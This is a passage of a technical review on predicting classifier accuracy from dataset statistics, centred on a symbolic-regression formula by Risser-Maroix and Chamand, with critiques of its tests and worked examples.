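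The team focused on a measure called D2, which adds up five statistics:

- the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words;
- class imbalance, which adds up how far each class's share is from an equal share;
- class diversity, the entropy of the class shares;
- the similarity between the word frequencies of the two most similar classes;
- the mutual information between the most frequent words of different classes.

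D2 had a correlation of −0.88 with the scores, so datasets with higher difficulty tended to have lower scores. The best sum the search found combined six statistics, and its correlation was hardly stronger. D2 also had a correlation of −0.90 with the scores of a character-level neural network, which the search had not used.

Class diversity probably influences the sum strongly. It equals the logarithm of the number of classes when they are equally common, which is 0.69 for two classes and 2.64 for 14, while the word ratio and the similarity can't exceed 1. Risser-Maroix and Chamand criticise the unweighted sum because it can only combine statistics of similar magnitude and has to leave out others, such as the size of the dataset. They later applied the rule-based and unweighted-sum methods to the same set of embeddings, and their own formula did better than both.

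Collins and colleagues tested D2 on published results for eight large text datasets, two of which, AG's News and DBpedia, were also among the original 27. The correlations ranged from −0.79 to −0.88. For fastText, a linear classifier, the correlation was −0.86, but this mostly reflects a gap between two groups of datasets. Five had a D2 below 3.8 and scores above 91, while the other three had a D2 above 4.3 and scores of 72 or less. Within the harder group, the score rose with D2 when it should have fallen, from 55.8 at a D2 of 4.32 to 60.4 at 4.42 and 72 at 4.51. Within the easier group, the correlation was also positive, at about 0.46. D2 apparently separates easy text datasets from hard ones, but this test gives no evidence that it can make finer distinctions.

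### Distances and small networks for images

*Efficient Image Dataset Classification Difficulty Estimation for Predicting Deep-Learning Accuracy* (Scheidegger, Istrate et al., 2018) compares three kinds of score for predicting the accuracy of ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on 13 image datasets. The true accuracies came from training the network in the same way on each dataset.

For each example, the silhouette score compares a, the average distance to the other examples in its class, with b, the average distance to the examples of the nearest other class. The example's score is 1 − a/b if a is smaller and b/a − 1 if b is smaller. The dataset's score is the average over its examples, which would be 0.77 for the tight toy classes and 0.10 for the stretched ones. To limit the number of pairs, the team used at most 1,000 images per dataset.

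Another kind of score is higher when the true classes match the clusters found by k-means, which groups the images without using their labels. The computation it requires grows only in proportion to the number of images.

Neither approach predicted accuracy well. The best r² for each was 0.31 across several ways of comparing or compressing the images. Clustering a pretrained network's outputs gave 0.30. Both approaches depend on overall distances between images, which may mostly reflect differences unrelated to the classes, such as background or lighting, that a trained network can learn to ignore.

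The third approach was to train a much smaller network, called a probe net, and use its accuracy as the score. Unlike a linear probe, a probe net has several layers and learns directly from the images. The r² for the ten designs ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 and was generally higher for larger probe nets. The standard version had three convolutional layers and needed about a fiftieth of ResNet-20's operations per image. After five passes through the training data, its r² was about 0.95, although its own accuracy was still rising. TAPAS, the architecture predictor mentioned earlier, estimates the difficulty of new datasets in a similar way.

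Scheidegger and colleagues report that using probe nets is 27 times faster than training the full network (97 times in the published version of the paper). Probe nets are a useful shortcut, but they are closer to landmarkers than to dataset statistics. A low score also doesn't show whether the cause is overlap between classes, too few images or the number of classes.

### Is difficulty a property of the dataset?

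Some of the difficulty doesn't depend on the algorithm. If the same feature values can occur with different labels, every classifier makes some mistakes, and the data's distribution determines the lowest possible error.

The rest of a dataset's difficulty depends on the classifier. Suppose class A has the values −1, 0 and 1, and class B has −6, −5, 5 and 6. Both class means are zero, so Fisher's ratio is zero, and by that measure the dataset is as hard as possible. The best linear classifier, which here is a single cut, misclassifies two of the seven examples. A nearest-neighbour classifier makes no mistakes, because every example's nearest neighbour is in the same class.

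In practice, many datasets are hard or easy for a wide range of classifiers. This is why small networks can predict the accuracy of ResNet-20 so well, and why one text measure can correlate with the scores of 12 models. But a fixed ranking of Bensusan and Kalousis's eight classifiers correlated only weakly with their true ranking on each dataset, so the choice of classifier still matters.

Researchers who want a single difficulty value for a dataset must choose what to measure difficulty against. *Class-wise Autoencoders Measure Classification Difficulty And Detect Label Mistakes* (2024) compares its score with the best published accuracy on 19 image datasets, mostly as listed in September 2024. The best published accuracy changes as methods improve, and it may make datasets that have attracted more research look easier. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* instead measures how briefly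 an image can flash on a screen before people fail to recognise the object.

*Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy* (Poli and Yilmaz, 2026) defines difficulty as the number of training steps needed for a 99% chance of reaching a chosen accuracy. If a training run of 50 steps succeeds half the time, it takes seven runs to reach a 99% chance, so the difficulty is 350 steps. The paper measures this for 11 models, nine of them linear, on five small datasets. The table gives the approximate number of steps for the best model at the highest accuracies reached, first on the training examples and then on the validation examples.

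| Dataset | Steps, training accuracy | Steps, validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wine | 10 | 1,000 |
| DNA | 10 | 10,000 |
| Breast cancer | 100 | 10,000 |
| Iris | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| *E. coli* | 100,000 | 1,000 |

*E. coli* goes from the hardest dataset to one of the two easiest, while DNA goes from one of the easiest to intermediate. The order also depends on the model. Logistic regression without regularisation took around 100 training steps on each of *E. coli*, breast cancer and Iris. A small neural network took about 100,000 steps on *E. coli*, 100 on breast cancer and 1,000 on Iris. Poli and Yilmaz conclude that difficulty depends on the algorithm and the target accuracy.

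The reversal for *E. coli* reflects how quickly models reached the dataset's own highest attainable accuracy, which is fairly low. Neither logistic regression without regularisation nor the small neural network ever reached 90% on the validation examples. The dataset is therefore easy by this definition but hard by the usual standard of accuracy. The highest validation accuracies often took hundreds of restarts, so the last column partly reflects lucky runs.

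The DNA result is more relevant to predicting test accuracy. Logistic regression has many weights relative to the number of examples in this dataset, so it can fit the training examples in a few steps without learning a rule that works on new ones. A complexity measure based on training error would therefore rate the dataset as easy.

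## How was a short formula for accuracy found by symbolic regression?

The difficulty measures in the previous section can contradict each other, so predicting accuracy requires a rule for combining them. Collins and colleagues added measures up, and the rules of Bensusan and Kalousis were hard to read. Risser-Maroix and Chamand used symbolic regression, in which a program starts from random formulas and improves them. They computed 19 statistics for 264 sets of embeddings, measured how accurately a linear classifier could label each set, and ran the program on three quarters of the sets. The best formula uses five of the statistics. On the remaining quarter, its predictions had a Pearson r of 0.967 and an r² of 0.932 against the measured accuracies. The paper came out in August 2022 and appeared at WACV, a computer vision conference, in 2023.

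### A meta-dataset of 264 rows

Each row of the meta-dataset represents one image dataset passed through one network. The 12 datasets cover handwritten digits, textures, faces, bird species, artworks and everyday objects. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have 10 classes each, while THINGS, a collection of object photographs, has 1,854. The 22 networks, or feature extractors, produce embeddings with 256 to 2,048 features.

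| Feature extractors | Networks | Rows in the meta-dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to classify ImageNet | 10 | 120 |
| Trained to recognise faces (FaceNet) | 1 | 12 |
| Trained on images with their captions (CLIP) | 3 | 36 |
| Untrained | 8 | 96 |

The untrained networks have random weights, so most of their embeddings are poor. Including them makes the meta-dataset cover hard cases as well as easy ones. Mismatched networks fill the middle of the range. For example, Risser-Maroix and Chamand expected FaceNet to do badly on CIFAR-10's general photographs, but better than a network with random weights.

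Every dataset appears in 22 rows and every network in 12, so the 264 rows contain less independent evidence than 264 unrelated datasets would.

### The 19 statistics

Risser-Maroix and Chamand wanted statistics that apply to any kind of data, are quick to compute and overlap as little as possible.

| What the statistics describe | Statistics |
|---|---|
| Size | Numbers of training examples, test examples, classes and features |
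| Spread | Between-class variance, within-class variance and their sum |
| Relations between features | Squared correlation, mean cosine |
| Relations between class means | Correlation, mean cosine |
| Directions in use | Shares of the dimensions needed to keep 50%, 75% and 99% of the variance |
| Distribution of values | Mean and standard deviation of all values, average and standard deviation of the kurtosis, average Shapiro–Wilk value |

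Kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and the Shapiro–Wilk value measures how closely a feature follows a bell curve. Both relate to the Gaussian assumption behind the exact theory, but neither is in the final formula. The formula uses these five statistics:

- B is the between-class variance, added up over all features.
- T is the total variance, which is B plus the within-class variance.
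- C is the number of classes.
- F is the feature correlation. To compute it, take the correlation between every pair of features, square it and average the results. F is 0 if no two features are correlated. A value of 0.02 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.14 in either direction.
- M is the mean cosine of the angle between class means.

Most of the statistics come from an earlier project by the same two researchers. *Fine-Tune Your Classifier* (Chamand, Risser-Maroix and colleagues, 2022) used the same 12 datasets with nine networks to predict a training setting called the temperature. The accuracy paper dropped the silhouette score and two other clustering measures from the earlier list and added five statistics, including T and M.

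### The accuracy to predict

The classifier in these experiments is a softmax classifier, a linear classifier that converts its scores into probabilities. If z₁, z₂, … are the scores of the classes, the probability of class c is

p(c) = exp(α·z_c) / Σⱼ exp(α·zⱼ)

Training adjusts the weights to give the correct classes high probabilities. Risser-Maroix and Chamand scaled every embedding and every class's weight vector to length one, so each score is the cosine of the angle between an embedding and a class's weight vector, and lies between −1 and 1.

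The number α is the inverse of the temperature, and it has a large effect because the scores span such a narrow range. Suppose there are 1,000 classes, the correct one scores 1 and all the others score −1. With α = 1, the correct class gets a probability of only 0.7%, so training keeps adjusting the weights for an example that the classifier already labels correctly. With α = 10, the probability is almost 100%. Chamand and colleagues trained a classifier at 51 values of α between 1 and 250 for each set of embeddings. The accuracy paper follows their procedure but does not list the values it used.

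For every row, Risser-Maroix and Chamand trained the classifier for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training examples, in batches of 2,048, and recorded the highest test accuracy it reached during training. They kept a dataset's standard split into training and test images if it had one. Otherwise they trained on three quarters of the images, or two thirds for datasets with few images per class.

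The recorded accuracy is a little higher than a user should expect, because it is the best of many measurements on the same test images. A user normally has to decide when to stop training without seeing the test results. The difference is probably small for a linear classifier, and the offset in a formula fitted to these accuracies absorbs part of it. Chamand and Risser-Maroix describe the same target in a short workshop version of the work, *Finding components of a good accuracy with XAI !*, but mention scaling only the embeddings, not the weights.

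### How a program evolves formulas

Ordinary regression starts from a fixed form, such as a weighted sum, and fits the weights. Symbolic regression has to find the form as well. Here, it built formulas from the 19 statistics and seven operations: addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, square root, logarithm and exponential. Even a single arrangement of five statistics, four operations that combine two values and two that transform one value can be filled in 19⁵ × 4⁴ × 3² ways, or about 5.7 billion, although many of the resulting formulas are equivalent.

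Genetic programming searches this space by trial, selection and recombination. Risser-Maroix and Chamand used gplearn, a free Python program. As gplearn's *Introduction to GP* explains, the program stores each formula as a tree. For log(B ÷ T), the logarithm is at the top, the division is below it, and B and T are the leaves. Any branch is itself a valid formula, so the program can replace one branch with another.

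One run works as follows:

1. The program creates 5,000 random trees.
2. It computes every formula's value for each row of the training data and gives the formula a score, called its fitness.
3. It draws a few formulas at random and picks the fittest of them, which is known as a tournament.
4. It changes the winner in one of the ways described below, or copies it unchanged, and puts the result in the next generation.
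5. It repeats the tournaments until the new generation also has 5,000 formulas, then returns to step 2.

After 20 generations, the run ends and the program reports its best formula. It has then scored 100,000 formulas, counting repeats.

As an invented example of crossover, suppose log(B ÷ d) wins a tournament, where d is the number of features. A second tournament picks a donor formula, say T + √(C × F). The program then replaces a random branch of the winner with a random branch of the donor. If it replaces d with √(C × F), the result is log(B ÷ √(C × F)).

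There are also three kinds of mutation. Subtree mutation replaces a branch with a new random one. Replacing B with B ÷ T, for example, would give log((B ÷ T) ÷ √(C × F)), which is the final formula except for M. Point mutation swaps single operations or variables for others of the same type, such as × for +. Hoist mutation shortens the formula by replacing a branch with a piece of itself, so √(C × F) might become C × F.

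Most changes make a formula worse, but the tournaments remove most of the failures. According to gplearn's *API reference*, the default tournament has 20 formulas, so the winner is on average in the top 5% of the population. By default, the program applies crossover to 90% of the winners and each kind of mutation to 1%, and it copies the remaining 7%. Risser-Maroix and Chamand report the population size and the number of generations but not these settings.

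Some operations have no valid result for certain inputs, such as division by zero, so gplearn uses protected versions to keep one bad row from ruining a formula. Division by a number very close to zero gives 1, and square roots and logarithms use the absolute value of their input. Trees also tend to grow without predicting any better. In the tournaments, gplearn therefore subtracts a penalty from the fitness for every element in the tree, so a new branch has to improve the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty it adds.

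Risser-Maroix and Chamand chose gplearn because it had placed among the top five methods in a large benchmark, *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (2021). They also tried another of the five, a deep learning method, but its formulas were longer and predicted less well. However, according to *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (2022), the five led in recovering known physics formulas exactly, while other methods had a higher r² on problems with no known formula. Predicting accuracy has no known formula, so the ranking they relied on measures something different from their task.

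*Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 symbolic regression methods and found that most of the best ones fit the constants inside a formula as part of the search. gplearn can try random constants, but it does not adjust them to fit the data. A newer program might therefore find a better formula for accuracy and would be worth trying, although no method in the benchmark was best on every dataset.

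### Choosing what to reward

The program improves whatever the fitness function measures, and Risser-Maroix and Chamand needed three attempts to find a suitable one.

They first scored formulas by r², the measure they ultimately cared about. The resulting formulas predicted poorly, even on the training rows. The paper doesn't explain why, but scale is a likely reason. To get a good r², a formula's values have to match the accuracies directly, so they must lie between 0 and 1. The formula they eventually found produces values like −1.2 for a set with an accuracy of about 74%. Without rescaling, its r² would be far below zero, and the program would discard it.

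Pearson r avoids this problem because a straight line fitted afterwards can turn the formula's values into accuracies. Rewarding a high correlation is the same as rewarding a high r² after the best linear rescaling.

But correlation also had a weakness, because the data mixed trained and untrained networks. Embeddings from trained networks give much higher accuracies, so a variable that is 1 for trained networks and 0 for untrained ones already has a correlation of 0.77 with accuracy. Guessing the average accuracy of each group would therefore explain 59% of the variance (0.77² ≈ 0.59). The program found formulas whose values formed two tight clusters, one for each group. A line through the two centres gave a high correlation, even though the formulas predicted little of the variation in accuracy within each group.

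The fitness function that worked computes the correlation separately for each group and keeps the weaker of the two:

fitness = min( |r for trained networks|, |r for untrained networks| )

Suppose one formula has a correlation of 0.95 among trained networks and 0.40 among untrained ones, and another has 0.80 and 0.75. The first has a fitness of 0.40 and the second 0.75, so the second ranks higher. A formula that only detects whether a network was trained has almost no correlation within either group, so its fitness is close to zero.

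This function does not require the two groups to lie on the same line. Because it uses absolute values, a formula could get a high score even if it rose with accuracy in one group and fell in the other. Risser-Maroix and Chamand acknowledge this, but in their plot of the final formula's predictions, both groups are scattered around a single line.

### The formula and how well it fits

They ran the program 1,000 times on the same training rows, three quarters of the meta-dataset, and then compared the resulting formulas on the remaining quarter. The formula with the highest r² on those test rows came up in six of the runs:

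G = ln( (B/T) / √(C · F · M) )

To turn G into an accuracy, they fitted a straight line to the training rows:

predicted accuracy = 0.2417 · G + 1.0327

The paper gives the formula's complexity as six nodes, counting only operations: a logarithm, a square root, two divisions and two multiplications. The expression tree has 11 elements when the five variables are included.

The paper contains two inconsistencies that could confuse anyone using the formula. First, its list of statistics describes the variable here called B as the within-class variance. The paper must have swapped the labels for within-class and between-class variance, because otherwise the predicted accuracy would rise as each class became more spread out, and because it compares B/T with Fisher's ratio, whose numerator is the between-class variance. Second, when the paper writes the formula as a sum of logarithms, it replaces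 the mean cosine between class means with their correlation. This change does not follow from the original formula.

Risser-Maroix and Chamand divide G into two parts, so that G = SEP − COR:

SEP = ln(B/T)

COR = ½ · ln(C · F · M)

SEP measures separability. B/T is the between-class share of the total variance. It contains the same information as the ratio of between-class to within-class variance, but it can't exceed 1, so SEP is at most 0.

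COR stands for correlation, although it also includes the number of classes. It grows when there are more classes, when the features carry more redundant information, or when the class means point in similar directions. Alone, SEP has a correlation of 0.65 with accuracy, and COR has a correlation of −0.87. The full formula reaches 0.967, so each part adds information that the other lacks.

Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the formula can also take this form:

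G = ln B − ln T − ½ ln C − ½ ln F − ½ ln M

Doubling the between-class share B/T adds 0.2417 · ln 2 to the predicted accuracy, or 16.8 percentage points. Doubling C, F or M subtracts half as much, 8.4 points. A dataset with four times as many classes therefore needs twice the between-class share for the same predicted accuracy. The weights of exactly one half come from the square root. They are partly a result of the search method, because gplearn does not fit constants, and a weight of 0.4 would have required a suitable one.

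Other runs also produced formulas with these variables. Across all 1,000 formulas, the five variables were among the six used most often, and the number of classes and the mean cosine between class means were the most common. The sixth, the within-class variance, is redundant because it equals T − B. Risser-Maroix and Chamand report that the other top formulas had a similar structure.

The r² of 0.932 on the test rows is only slightly below the square of Pearson r, 0.935, so the scale and offset fitted to the training rows were almost ideal for the test rows too. This r² means that the typical error is about 26% of the standard deviation of the accuracies. If that standard deviation were 30 percentage points, the typical error would be about 8 points. The formula would then be accurate enough to tell an easy set of embeddings from a hard one, but often not accurate enough to choose between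 two good networks. The r² is somewhat optimistic, because Risser-Maroix and Chamand used the test rows to pick the formula.

### A worked example

Suppose a set of embeddings has 100 classes, a between-class share of 0.3, a feature correlation of 0.02 and a mean cosine of 0.5 between class means. The product under the root is 100 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 1, so the root is also 1. G is then ln 0.3, or −1.204, and the predicted accuracy is 0.2417 × (−1.204) + 1.0327 = 0.742, or about 74%.

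The predicted accuracy would rise to 91% if the between-class share were raised to 0.6, or to 83% if either the feature correlation or the mean cosine were halved. The table shows how the prediction changes when only the number of classes changes.

| Classes | √(C · F · M) | G | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316 | −0.053 | 102% |
| 100 | 1 | −1.204 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 3.162 | −2.355 | 46% |

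Each tenfold increase in the number of classes lowers the predicted accuracy by about 28 percentage points, whatever the starting number. With 10 classes, the formula predicts an impossible accuracy of 102%, which the next section interprets.

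## Does the short formula explain accuracy?

We can't conclude that the formula explains accuracy, even though it fits the meta-dataset it came from and several of its terms agree with theory. Its prediction changes drastically under some transformations that an ordinary linear classifier could undo. The image test used the same datasets and networks as the training rows. The only test with new datasets used 28 sets of text embeddings, and the formula's r² there was 0.46.

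In full, the formula is

predicted accuracy = 0.2417 · ln( (B/T) / √(C · F · M) ) + 1.0327

where B is the between-class variance, T the total variance, C the number of classes, F the feature correlation and M the mean cosine between class means.

### The authors' reading

Risser-Maroix and Chamand think the formula confirms what researchers had already learned about training classifiers. They compare its separability part, ln(B/T), with Fisher's criterion, which some researchers have used directly as a loss for deep networks. Cross-entropy, which penalises low probabilities for the correct class, is a more popular loss, and many refinements of it also push classes apart and pull the examples of each class together.

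More classes are harder to tell apart. In an experiment the paper cites, accuracy on bird photographs fell 15 points, from 97% to 82%, when the labels changed from 13 broad groups to 200 finer ones. The formula's class term alone would give a fall of 33 points. The two figures need not agree, because relabelling also changes the other statistics. With 13 broad groups, differences between species count as within-class variance, which lowers B/T and offsets part of the benefit of having fewer classes.

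For F and M, the paper cites research on decorrelation. Networks were more accurate and trained more smoothly with a penalty that keeps weight vectors nearly perpendicular to each other. Correlated inputs tend to slow training, and some self-supervised methods decorrelate features to prevent collapse. These findings are about training networks, whereas a linear probe receives fixed embeddings. They make a link between F and probe accuracy plausible, but they don't show how decorrelating a probe's features affects its accuracy.

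### Freezing one variable at a time

To find out which variables matter most, Risser-Maroix and Chamand replaced each one with its mean and recomputed the predictions.

| Variable held at its mean | Pearson r | r² |
|---|---|---|
| Between-class variance B | −0.05 | −2.18 |
| Number of classes C | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Total variance T | 0.80 | −1.28 |
| Feature correlation F | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Mean cosine M | 0.94 | 0.88 |
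| None | 0.97 | 0.93 |

They conclude that B is the most important variable. But B is the numerator of the between-class share, B/T, and freezing B while T varies exaggerates its importance, because this adds error to the formula as well as removing information. Suppose one set of embeddings has B = 0.03 and T = 0.1, and another has B = 0.3 and T = 1. The between-class share is 0.3 in both. With B frozen at its mean of 0.165, the shares become 1.65, which is impossible, and 0.165. The predicted accuracies then differ by 56 points, although the two sets are equally separable.

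Freezing B/T as a whole is fairer. Only the rest of the formula then varies, and the absolute correlation with accuracy is 0.87, compared with 0.65 when C, F and M are frozen together. By this comparison, separability matters less than the rest of the formula on this meta-dataset, though both contribute.

With T frozen, the reported r² of −1.28 mostly reflects a scale and offset that no longer fit. The correlation r is still 0.80, so a refitted straight line would have an r² of about 0.64 on these rows. A statistic's importance also depends on the test used to measure it. Of the 19 statistics, M has the strongest correlation with accuracy on its own, but freezing it harms the predictions least.

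### Which variance is B?

The Fisher interpretation holds only if the paper swapped its labels for the two variances, sb_trace (here B) and sw_trace. Risser-Maroix and Chamand ran two other methods on the same meta-dataset that help settle whether it did. One was an unweighted sum of the logarithms of the statistics, in the style of Collins and colleagues, and the best such sum adds ln(sb_trace) and subtracts ln(sw_trace). The other was Cubist, the rule-finding program that Bensusan and Kalousis used, and the rule printed in the paper gives sb_trace a weight of +0.83.

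Neither program uses the variables' names, so the signs come from the measured accuracies, and they fit the between-class reading. Correlated inputs could explain one sign in one regression, but three different fits support this reading. The names also support it, since b and w usually stand for "between" and "within". Chamand and colleagues and the workshop paper by Chamand and Risser-Maroix use the same definitions, so the description most likely contains a mistake that carried over from paper to paper.

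The logarithmic version of the formula names the correlation between class means instead of their mean cosine, which is harder to explain. The original formula, the freezing test and the discussion all use the cosine. However, the paper also counts three variables shared by the formula and the unweighted sum, which is correct only if the formula contains the correlation; with the cosine, they share two. The cosine is the better choice for anyone applying the formula, because the reported freezing results refer to it, but the regressions on logarithms may have used the correlation.

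### Do decorrelated features raise accuracy?

F may matter for a reason that Risser-Maroix and Chamand don't discuss. If all d features are rescaled to the same variance, the effective number of directions in which the embeddings vary, as measured by the participation ratio, is

D = 1 / (F + 1/d)

With 1,000 features and F = 0.02, D is 48. When F is well above 1/d, D is close to 1/F, so C · F is roughly the number of classes per direction. A hundred classes in these 48 directions would be about two per direction, and this crowding could plausibly make classes harder to separate. The few-shot formula by Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky gives this idea some support. With few examples and little spread along the line between the class means, its signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the dimension, and 1/F also appears under a square root in the short formula. The match is loose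 because their dimension describes the spread within a class, while F describes all the examples together.

Even so, decorrelating the features of a given embedding does not necessarily improve accuracy. Whitening is a linear transformation that gives every feature a variance of 1 and removes all correlations. A linear classifier without regularisation can undo it by adjusting its weights, so the best accuracy it can reach stays the same. But whitening makes F zero, and the formula then divides by zero. gplearn's protected division returns 1 in this case, so the formula would predict 103% accuracy for any whitened embedding.

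M has a similar weakness because it depends on where the origin lies. Subtracting the overall mean from every embedding doesn't affect a linear classifier that has offsets. But it changes the mean cosine to −1/(C − 1) if the classes are equally common and their centred means are equally long. The square root in the printed formula may then have no real value, while gplearn would ignore the minus sign. For 100 classes with an original M of 0.5, centring would raise the prediction by 47 percentage points.

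Chamand and colleagues modified the usual linear classifier by scaling the embeddings and weight vectors to length one and removing the offsets, so whitening or centring could change its accuracy. But there is no reason to expect a change of the size that the formula predicts.

The temperature may also contribute to the effect of F. Chamand and colleagues found that F correlated more strongly with the best temperature than any of the other 20 statistics they tested. If the temperatures used for the accuracy paper suited some embeddings better than others, F could partly measure that mismatch.

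### Why are the numbers of examples and features missing?

The formula includes neither the number of features nor the number of training examples, although the search could have used both and their ratio matters in the exact theory. The theory could still be right, because this meta-dataset is poorly suited to revealing the effect of either number.

Each dataset has a fixed number of training examples, so this number takes at most 12 values across the 12 datasets, and the number per class tends to fall as the number of classes rises. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 50,000 training images, or 5,000 and 500 per class. THINGS has 1,854 classes and about 14 images per class, even before the split into training and test images. The formula's penalty for more classes could therefore be partly a penalty for fewer examples per class. If the total number of images were fixed, the number per class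 would be proportional to 1/C, and the √n in the few-shot formula would become the 1/√C found here. More classes also give the classifier more wrong classes to choose from, and 12 datasets are too few to separate the two effects.

The number of features varies only eightfold. Six network designs appear both trained and untrained, so classifiers with the same number of features often have very different accuracies. F may also contain much of the relevant information. At F = 0.02, going from 1,000 to 2,000 features raises the effective dimension only from 48 to 49.

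A formula that leaves out the number of training examples can predict a rise in accuracy when accuracy would actually fall. Suppose the true class means account for 10% of the variance. With 10 training examples per class, errors in the estimated means add about 9 points, so the measured between-class share is 19%. If the other statistics stay the same, the predicted accuracy is 16 points higher than it would be with unlimited examples, although a classifier trained on so few examples would normally be less accurate.

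### Predictions above 100%

The formula is linear in the logarithms of its inputs, so its predictions can go above 100% or below 0%, whereas real accuracy levels off near 100%. In a perfect case with 1,000 features and 10 classes, all the examples of each class have the same embedding, so B/T is 1. The ten resulting points span at most nine directions, so F is at least about 0.11. At that minimum, with M = 0.5, the formula predicts 110% accuracy. Such a prediction is best read as "close to 100%", and a user can cap it. In the previous section's example, the predicted accuracy of 74% for 100 classes would fall to −9% for 100,000.

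A constant loss of 28 points for every tenfold increase in classes is also unlikely to hold in general. Suppose the correct class beats any one rival with 99.9% probability, independently of the others. Accuracy is then 99% with 10 classes, 91% with 100 and 37% with 1,000, so the loss grows from 8 points to 54. On real data, some examples are much harder than others, which spreads the decline over a wider range of class counts and may make the loss per tenfold increase look more constant. *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes* handles the problem more carefully by defining a measure of separation between correct and incorrect classes that doesn't depend on the number of classes, then using it to extrapolate accuracy to more classes.

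### What did the image test measure?

Risser-Maroix and Chamand picked the formula by its r² on only 66 test rows, so some of its advantage over other formulas is probably luck. They also fitted a linear regression to the logarithms of the same five statistics. The regression did better than the formula on the training rows, but its test r² was 0.921, compared with 0.932 for the formula. One would expect this if choosing by test score had slightly raised the formula's test r². The lower figure is probably the fairer estimate, although the choice of the five variables also depended on the test rows.

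The random split is a more serious problem. For an average test row, the training set contains about 16 rows from the same dataset and eight from the same network. A predictor can do well on this split by learning which datasets are easy and which networks are good. The formula doesn't contain the datasets' names, but C takes nine different values across the 12 datasets, so it nearly identifies them. A useful baseline would predict accuracy by adding the network's typical deviation from the average to the dataset's average accuracy. The paper doesn't include this baseline, so it's unclear how much of the r² of 0.93 reflects these averages.

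In their work on temperature, Chamand and colleagues used a stricter test, leaving out all the rows of one dataset at a time. Their regression on all the statistics had a median correlation of 0.96 across the omitted datasets, but the mean was 0.88 and the standard deviation 0.12, so it did much worse on some of them. *Prediction of Expected Performance for a Genetic Programming Classifier* uses an even stricter test. It also finds its predictors by symbolic regression, but fits them on synthetic problems with two features and balanced classes, then tests them on real datasets with more features and unequal classes.

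No independent replication of the short formula seems to exist. In a related test, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) predicted the difficulty of whole datasets from their statistics, with an r² of only 0.28. The most influential statistics were the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier, the mix of classes among an example's five nearest neighbours, and Fisher's ratio. The test used different data and classifiers, so it doesn't refute the formula. It supports a role for class separation and shows that an r² above 0.9 is unusual for this kind of problem.

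### The test on text

To test the formula on text, Risser-Maroix and Chamand combined seven text datasets, with between 10 and 1,043 classes, with four pretrained language networks. All the predictors in the table use the same five statistics and were fitted only to image data. A decision tree predicts by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the statistics, and a random forest averages the predictions of many such trees.

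| Predictor | Pearson r | r² | r² after recalibration on the text data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.619 | 0.305 | 0.383 |
| Decision tree | 0.794 | 0.193 | 0.631 |
| Random forest | 0.723 | −0.072 | 0.523 |
| Short formula | 0.862 | 0.457 | 0.743 |

The paper gives the last column only for the formula. The other three values are squares of Pearson r, which measure the fit after the best straight-line correction. This correction is fitted to the accuracies of the same 28 cases, so 0.743 is the best attainable fit, not a result on held-out cases. The formula still fits best when every method gets the same correction.

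Recalibrating the formula on text changes the slope only from 0.2417 to 0.2508, but lowers the offset from 1.0327 to 0.9121. The image version therefore overestimates accuracy on text by about 12 points or a little more, but a given change in the five statistics has almost the same effect in both versions. This is the best evidence that the formula captures something beyond its own meta-dataset, because the search for the formula used neither the text datasets nor the networks.

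The test still has only 28 cases, and two of the seven datasets are the same collection of New Year's resolutions with different labels. Even if all 28 cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the formula's r would run from about 0.72 to 0.93, which includes the decision tree's 0.79. Risser-Maroix and Chamand call the results promising but "not perfect". They suggest that the small number of cases may explain why r² is so sensitive, and note that B, C and M have significantly different averages in the text and image data. They recommend adding audio, video, graphs and tables.

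### What would settle its standing?

Other methods fitted to the image data gave the five logarithms weights similar to the formula's. The weights from linear regression had a cosine similarity of 0.992 with the formula's, where 1 would mean identical proportions. Cubist produced two rules, with similarities of 0.947 and 0.979. The five statistics also contain most of the information useful to tree-based methods. Cutting the inputs from 19 to these five lowered the random forest's r² on the image test from 0.925 to 0.906 and raised the decision tree's from 0.887 to 0.894. This agreement makes it unlikely that the formula is just a quirk of the search, but all the fits used the same 12 datasets and would share any bias in them.

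A convincing test would fix the formula and both constants in advance, then apply them to new networks and datasets. The baseline of dataset and network averages wouldn't work there, because it has no averages for new cases, but it could show how much of the original result needs explaining. If the formula predicted well, it would be a useful general predictor, whatever the reasons for its success.

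Testing whether the formula explains accuracy requires changing one thing at a time. Starting from a single set of embeddings, a researcher could remove classes, cut the number of training images per class, drop features at random or whiten them, and train a new linear classifier after each change. Cutting the number of images per class is the most revealing test, because the formula can predict a rise in accuracy where theory predicts a fall. Correcting B for errors in the estimated class means would show whether a better measurement fixes the problem or whether the formula needs the number of examples as a sixth variable.

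## Can accuracy be read from a network's weights?

A network's weights determine its output for every input, and therefore its accuracy on a given test set. Some predictors estimate that accuracy from the weights without using the test set. They can be accurate to within a few percentage points for networks like the ones they were fitted to, but are less reliable on other networks. They mostly detect signs that training went well, and these signs don't explain why a network is accurate.

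Because the prediction usually saves only the testing, it is most useful for a published network whose training and test data are private.

### Statistics of each layer's weights

Unterthiner and colleagues trained about 30,000 small networks on each of four image collections: MNIST and SVHN (digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). Each network had three convolutional layers and a final linear layer, with 4,970 weights and offsets in total. The training settings varied, including the optimiser, learning rate, starting weights and share of the training images used. Networks this small have limited accuracy, and the best one on CIFAR-10, in greyscale, was 56% accurate.

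The main predictor uses 56 numbers: the mean, variance, minimum, maximum, median and two quartiles of the weights and of the offsets in each of four layers. The team fitted three kinds of regression to 15,000 networks per collection and tested them on the rest. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, did best overall. The table shows their r² for different inputs.

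| Input | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 layer statistics | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| All 4,970 weights and offsets | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
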